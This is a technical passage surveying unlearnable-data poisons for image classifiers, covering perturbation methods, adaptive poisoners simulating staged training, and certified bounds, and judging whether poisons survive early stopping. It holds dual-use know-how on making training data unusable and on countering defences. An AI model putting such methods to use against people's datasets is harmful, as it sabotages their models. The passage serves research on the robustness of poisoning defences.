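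Average accuracy over checkpoints is a poor substitute for maximum accuracy. If a model scores 60% at one checkpoint and 10% at the other 99, its average is 10.5%, but a trainer with clean validation images can still use them to select the 60% checkpoint.

The simplified problems that poisoners solve in practice don't control the order of learning either. A low loss on a surrogate shows that a network can use the perturbation, but not that it will use it before learning what frogs look like. The network sees the pictures from the first training step, and the perturbation budget limits how strongly the perturbation can compete with them. The poisoner also doesn't know the trainer's random starting weights, so the perturbation has to provide a strong signal to almost any untrained network.

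Planning for early stopping is in one respect easier than the original two-level problem, because the period that matters may be only the first three epochs, or about 1,170 steps instead of 39,000. Simulating it 250 times would take about 293,000 steps, as many as seven or eight full training runs, and tracing the gradients back would multiply that by a small factor. This is a lot of computation, but it is possible. The gradients might be too noisy to use after so many steps, and the poisoner would still need the perturbation to work for the rest of the run. None of the methods below takes this direct approach.

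### Patterns that models learn quickly

A poisoner can also make several kinds of perturbation, train a few networks on each, and release the kind that gives the lowest peak accuracy. This needs no new method, and the poisoner already has the clean images needed to measure accuracy. Based on the evidence from 2022, the poisoner would choose a pattern of four or 16 coloured regions.

These patterns probably work well because large flat squares produce a strong response in almost any convolutional network, even an untrained one. The squares are slightly visible, however. A smaller perturbation budget would hide them better but weaken the signal, so the model would presumably learn more from the pictures before it relied on the pattern.

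A low peak in accuracy does not protect a poison against other defences. Adversarial training reached at least 85% accuracy on the four-region pattern, so the pattern is a good choice only against a trainer who relies on early stopping.

### Does the surrogate's age matter?

Error-minimising noise is made with a surrogate trained for only a few batches, and its peaks in the 2022 study were about 33%. Error-maximising noise is made with a fully trained surrogate, and the 250-step version had a peak of 57%. One possible explanation is that perturbations affect a network most when they were made for networks at a similar stage of training. Noise from a briefly trained surrogate would then take effect in the first epochs, while noise from a fully trained one would take effect only after the trainer's model had learned similar features.

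The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how long the surrogate trained, because one method lowers the loss and the other raises it. The error-minimising surrogate also trained on perturbed images, while the error-maximising one trained on clean images.

Hypocritical noise is a better comparison because it lowers the loss but uses a trained surrogate. Dang and colleagues didn't report peak accuracies for it, but their staged training results give some indication of what a model can still learn after returning to an early checkpoint. The table shows the percentage accuracy of staged training alone.

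| Network | Error-minimising | Hypocritical | Error-maximising |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 58.63 | 81.75 | 82.48 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.44 | 59.28 | 72.81 |
| VGG-16 | 69.97 | 50.13 | 64.56 |
| DenseNet-121 | 56.65 | 49.30 | 55.53 |
| WideResNet-28 | 37.43 | 38.51 | 45.71 |
| WideResNet-34 | 79.43 | 82.11 | 72.29 |
| Average | 63.43 | 60.18 | 65.56 |

The explanation fits the ResNet-18 results very well. The two perturbations made with mature surrogates left about 82% accuracy, and the one made with a young surrogate left 59%. For ResNet-50 and VGG-16, however, hypocritical noise left accuracy about 20 points lower than error-minimising noise did, and the averages over all six networks are close. Hypocritical noise also had a different kind of budget, a limit on its total length.

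Other results count against the surrogate's age as the main cause. Two error-maximising attacks with fully trained surrogates had peak accuracies of 45% and 57%. REM trains its surrogate for about 13 epochs, but its highest accuracy across four learning rates was almost the same as that of sample-wise error-minimising noise. Synthetic patterns use no surrogate, and their peaks range from about 25% to 76%. A young surrogate may be one way to find a pattern that networks learn early, but it isn't necessary, and nobody has shown that it is sufficient.

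A direct test would take little compute. A poisoner could save one surrogate at several epochs, run the same search against each copy, and measure the peak accuracy of new networks trained on each resulting poisoned dataset.

### Perturbations from several checkpoints

A poisoner can use a surrogate from several stages of its training. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Ensemble Protection*, argued that a perturbation should exploit weaknesses of the whole training process, because the poisoner can't know what network or training strategy the trainer will use. They looked for slightly altered images that a network would misclassify at every stage of normal training. They reasoned that a network trained on images that normal training ignores will tend to ignore normal images.

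The procedure on CIFAR-10 has three parts.

1. Train one ResNet-18 on clean images for 120 epochs and save it every eight epochs, which gives 15 checkpoints.
2. For each class, choose a wrong target class, five places further down the list. At each checkpoint, compute the average output of the second-to-last layer for images of the target class.
3. Adjust each image so that its own output at that layer moves towards the target average at all 15 checkpoints. Repeat this 30 times, with 15 smaller corrective updates each time to reduce the randomness of the combined gradient.

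Chen and colleagues call the method efficient because it trains only one surrogate network, whereas an ordinary ensemble would need 15. But making the perturbations takes 900 gradient computations per image (30 rounds of 30), compared with 120 for training the surrogate.

The ensemble is useful only if the checkpoints differ. Chen and colleagues compared the gradients for 1,000 images at epochs 24, 48, 72, 96 and 120 and found them close to perpendicular, about as different as the gradients of five separate architectures. This gives the perturbation more variety but also makes it difficult to cover a whole run. If n gradients are perpendicular and equally long, a small step along their average affects each checkpoint only 1/√n as much as an equal step aimed at that checkpoint alone, or 26% as much with 15 checkpoints.

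The perturbations are nevertheless very strong against ordinary training. With a budget of only 2/255, they reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 14.68%, while the best earlier method reduced it to 41.35%. With a budget of 8/255, they reduced it to below 5.7%.

These results don't test the poison against early stopping, because they give only one accuracy per network, and the networks were trained for 120 epochs. Using checkpoints from different epochs doesn't imply a low peak either, because all 15 come from training on clean images, while the trainer's checkpoints come from training on perturbed ones. The earliest of the 15 is from epoch 8, which is after the three-epoch window that Dang and colleagues observed. A poisoner who wanted to close that window would need surrogates from the first few epochs of training on the perturbed images. *MetaPoison* similarly used surrogates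 at different epochs, but for targeted attacks.

### The mutual-information method

Another approach is to look for a property that makes perturbations effective and optimise it. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues proposed the mutual information between the features a network computes from a clean image and those it computes from the perturbed version. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. If it is low, what the network learned about perturbed images should be of little use on clean ones.

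They trained ResNet-18 on several unlearnable datasets and estimated this quantity for each. The estimate was 0.71 for clean data, 0.67 for random noise, 0.64 for error-minimising noise and 0.59 for error-maximising noise. The loss of accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the loss of mutual information, but its rank correlation with linear separability was only 0.03 for the perturbations alone and 0.28 for the perturbed images.

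Mutual information is hard to optimise directly, so they lower the spread of the features within each class instead. For image j in a batch, with feature vector z_j and label y_j, the main part of their loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{\sum_{k:\, y_k \ne y_j} e^{z_j \cdot z_k/\tau}}{\sum_{k:\, y_k = y_j} e^{z_j \cdot z_k/\tau}}\right)$$

The temperature τ controls how much the most similar pairs dominate. The loss is low when an image's features resemble those of its own class and differ from those of other classes. The poisoner alternates between training a surrogate normally on the perturbed images and adjusting the perturbations to lower this loss. The procedure runs for 100 epochs, each with ten pixel steps of 0.2/255.

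The theory behind the method is weaker than its results. Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound on mutual information that falls as the spread of the features falls, assuming each class's features are roughly normally distributed. They treat another term in the bound as constant, although it also depends on the perturbations. Halving every feature value, for example, reduces the spread but leaves mutual information unchanged. A second theorem gives an upper bound on the error rate for clean images, which rises as mutual information falls. A poisoner would need a lower bound, because the error rate doesn't have to rise when its upper bound does.

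ResNet-18 finished with 9.95% accuracy on the resulting images, and a vision transformer with 15.5%. Moderate adversarial training, with changes of 6/255, gave 46% accuracy, compared with at least 76% for each of the nine other perturbations tested. Image compression still restored accuracy to 81%, and cleaning the images with a diffusion model restored it to 86%.

These experiments did not include early stopping as a defence. Zhu and colleagues did plot training and test accuracy after every epoch, and they describe test accuracy as steadier under their method than under error-maximising noise. This is encouraging for a poisoner, but they give no peak values, and accuracy could have peaked before the first test. Their initial learning rate was 0.5, five times the usual rate, so by the rough conversion used earlier, the first test came after the equivalent of five epochs at 0.1. In Dang and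 colleagues' run, clean accuracy was already falling by then.

A convincing test would use a lower learning rate and measure accuracy many times in the first epoch. The method might benefit from training its surrogate from random weights on perturbed images. But ten steps of 0.2/255 per epoch allow a pixel value to cross the whole permitted range in eight epochs, so the final perturbations may mostly reflect the surrogate late in training.

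### Attacks that simulate staged training

Dang and colleagues tested their own staged training against a poisoner who knows about it, which is the closest thing to a published attack on an early-checkpoint defence. They recomputed error-minimising noise and REM with a surrogate that used staged training. In other versions, the poisoner simulated the trainer's random colour changes to the images, either alone or together with staged training. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The "full pipeline" is staged training with colour changes, followed by fine-tuning.

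| Perturbation and what the poisoner simulated | Ordinary | Ordinary, colour | Staged | Full pipeline | Highest of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, nothing | 19.93 | 60.03 | 58.63 | 87.05 | 87.05 |
| Error-minimising, colour changes | 23.19 | 80.30 | 68.23 | 81.19 | 81.19 |
| Error-minimising, staged training | 91.57 | 92.86 | 69.33 | 93.48 | 93.48 |
| Error-minimising, both | 93.29 | 93.01 | 71.18 | 93.54 | 93.54 |
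| REM, nothing | 21.86 | 55.62 | 82.11 | 78.86 | 82.11 |
| REM, colour changes | 61.03 | 72.36 | 65.06 | 78.34 | 78.34 |
| REM, staged training | 35.22 | 81.84 | 54.59 | 84.93 | 84.93 |
| REM, both | 60.13 | 79.93 | 55.52 | 81.81 | 81.81 |

Simulating staged training made error-minimising noise ineffective. Ordinary training, without any defence, reached 91.57% accuracy, almost the same as on clean images. The class-wise form of the noise also failed, with accuracy at 92.80%.

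A likely reason is that staged training helped the surrogate learn from the pictures, as intended, which left the perturbations little to contribute to lowering the loss. This can't be the whole explanation, because hypocritical noise also comes from a surrogate that recognises the pictures, and it works well against ordinary training. The difference may lie in how the poisoner alternates between updating the surrogate and updating the perturbations.

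For REM, simulating staged training cut the accuracy of plain staged training from 82.11% to 54.59%, and ordinary training still reached only 35%. REM may have kept some effect because its simulated adversary keeps raising the loss, which leaves loss for the perturbations to reduce even when the surrogate recognises the pictures. However, the full pipeline reached 84.93%, 6 points more than on the original REM.

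Dang and colleagues concluded that knowing about staged training doesn't help the poisoner. That doesn't always hold for plain staged training, which became much less useful against REM. The conclusion is fair for the full pipeline, and also for a trainer who can try all four methods and choose the best, since the highest accuracy rose from 82% to 85%.

By the same measure, simulating only the colour changes helped the poisoner. The highest accuracy fell by 6 points for error-minimising noise and by 4 for REM, although accuracy from ordinary training on the new REM images rose to 61%. Knowing about a defence can therefore help a poisoner, but these attacks became stronger against one training method by becoming weaker against another. The adaptive objective takes the maximum over setups to prevent this trade-off.

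These experiments don't settle whether a poisoner could defeat early stopping. They changed how the surrogate trains, but didn't optimise the perturbations to keep clean accuracy low at early checkpoints. Dang and colleagues also tried only one way of simulating their defence, and a poisoner with more at stake might find a better one. The synthetic patches limited plain staged training to 43% accuracy on ResNet-18 without simulating it.

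### Attempts at guarantees

A poisoner who could prove a limit on clean accuracy wouldn't need to test every training setup. No such limit can cover all possible weights, because some weights classify clean CIFAR-10 images with 95% accuracy whatever the poisoner does. Proving a limit therefore requires an assumption about which models the trainer can end up with.

#### Certified learnability

In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang and colleagues restrict the guarantee to models whose weights lie close to those of a surrogate. They take a surrogate trained on the unlearnable dataset, add random noise to its weights many times, and measure the clean accuracy of each noisy copy. Let h_q(θ) be the accuracy that a share q of the noisy copies of θ do not exceed. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then for any weights θ′ within a distance η of the surrogate's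 weights θ,

$$h_q(\theta') \le h_{q'}(\theta), \qquad q' = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q) + \eta/\sigma\big)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The inequality holds because moving the centre of the noise by a small distance can change the probability of any outcome only by a limited amount.

Suppose q is 90% and η equals σ. Then q′ is Φ(1.28 + 1), or about 98.9%. If 98.9% of the surrogate's noisy copies score at most 20% on clean images, then so do at least 90% of the noisy copies of any model within distance η of the surrogate. The bound gets looser as q or η increases.

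The guarantee covers random noise around a model, but a trainer's weights are not drawn at random. The remaining 10% could include a good model, and a trainer with clean images could search for it.

The certificate covers an early checkpoint only if its weights lie within the distance η of the surrogate's, which is unlikely. In their presentation of the work, Wang and colleagues treat weight recovery, the fine-tuning on clean images described earlier, as a test outside the certified set. Most of that recovery needed a total weight change of at most 1. By a rough calculation, two ResNet-18 networks with different random weights start at least 50 apart by the same measure. A model trained from different starting weights and stopped after three epochs would therefore almost certainly be outside the set.

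The poisoner could also compute a certificate around an early checkpoint, but it would apply only to models close to that checkpoint. Wang and colleagues list a larger certified set among the improvements still to be made.

#### Bayes error

Zhang and colleagues targeted the Bayes error, which doesn't depend on the training method. It limits the accuracy of every classifier, whether training ended at epoch 3 or epoch 100. On CIFAR-10, their perturbations raised the estimated Bayes error from 0.06 to 0.25. If the estimate were exact, no checkpoint could classify more than about 75% of such perturbed images correctly.

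However, the Bayes error doesn't limit accuracy on clean images. If it did, the limit would apply to early checkpoints too, but a model can do better on clean images than on the data it learned from. For example, if 20% of the labels in a dataset are wrong at random, no classifier can be expected to agree with more than 80% of them, but one that always predicts the most common label for each kind of image could be right about every clean example.

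The proof that the estimated error never falls also has a gap. It requires the gradient of the objective to change smoothly, but Zhang and colleagues show only that the gradient is bounded. The objective includes the probability of the most likely class, so it has a kink wherever two classes tie for most likely, and raising the Bayes error pushes images towards those ties.

They also prove that the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of images n grows. The bound on its error contains a term proportional to

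$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma^{d/2}}$$

where d is the number of features and σ is now the width of the neighbourhood over which the estimate averages. ResNet-18 produces 512 features per image. With σ = 0.9 and 50,000 images, this term is about 2 billion before multiplication by an unknown constant. A wider neighbourhood makes the term smaller but increases another part of the error bound. The theorem therefore gives little reason to trust the estimate for images.

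The 28% accuracy given earlier for these perturbations comes from ordinary 100-epoch training, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test early stopping.

#### Sharpness-based learnability

Ye and colleagues measured something that changes during training, which makes their approach look more relevant to early checkpoints. For the weights θ_l of layer l at epoch t, they calculate how much a small change v can alter the training loss while the other layers stay fixed:

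$$\text{SAL}(\theta_l, \epsilon, t) = \max_{\|v\| \le \epsilon} \big| L(\theta_l + v) - L(\theta_l) \big|$$

They use an ε of 0.05 and ten gradient steps to find the change. They call a weight learnable if it has a value above a threshold set from a clean training run. Their "unlearnable distance" is the ratio described earlier, the average number of learnable weights relative to the clean run.

This measure describes completed training runs and doesn't bound accuracy. It uses the loss on the perturbed training images, so it doesn't show whether the model can classify clean ones. Once a network has fitted the perturbation, its loss is near zero, and small changes to its weights may hardly affect it. The measure may therefore partly reflect how quickly the network fits its training data.

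On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the ratio was between 1.28 and 2.27 for five of the six perturbations, which would make the data more learnable than clean images. But test accuracy for those five was only between 1.2% and 5%.

Early checkpoints count towards the average, but three epochs out of 100 have little influence on it. Ye and colleagues observed that a small linear classifier trained on unlearnable data first moved towards a good solution and then away from it. They inferred that the perturbations don't have their full effect early in training. A poisoner could lower the average over the whole run without changing that early period.
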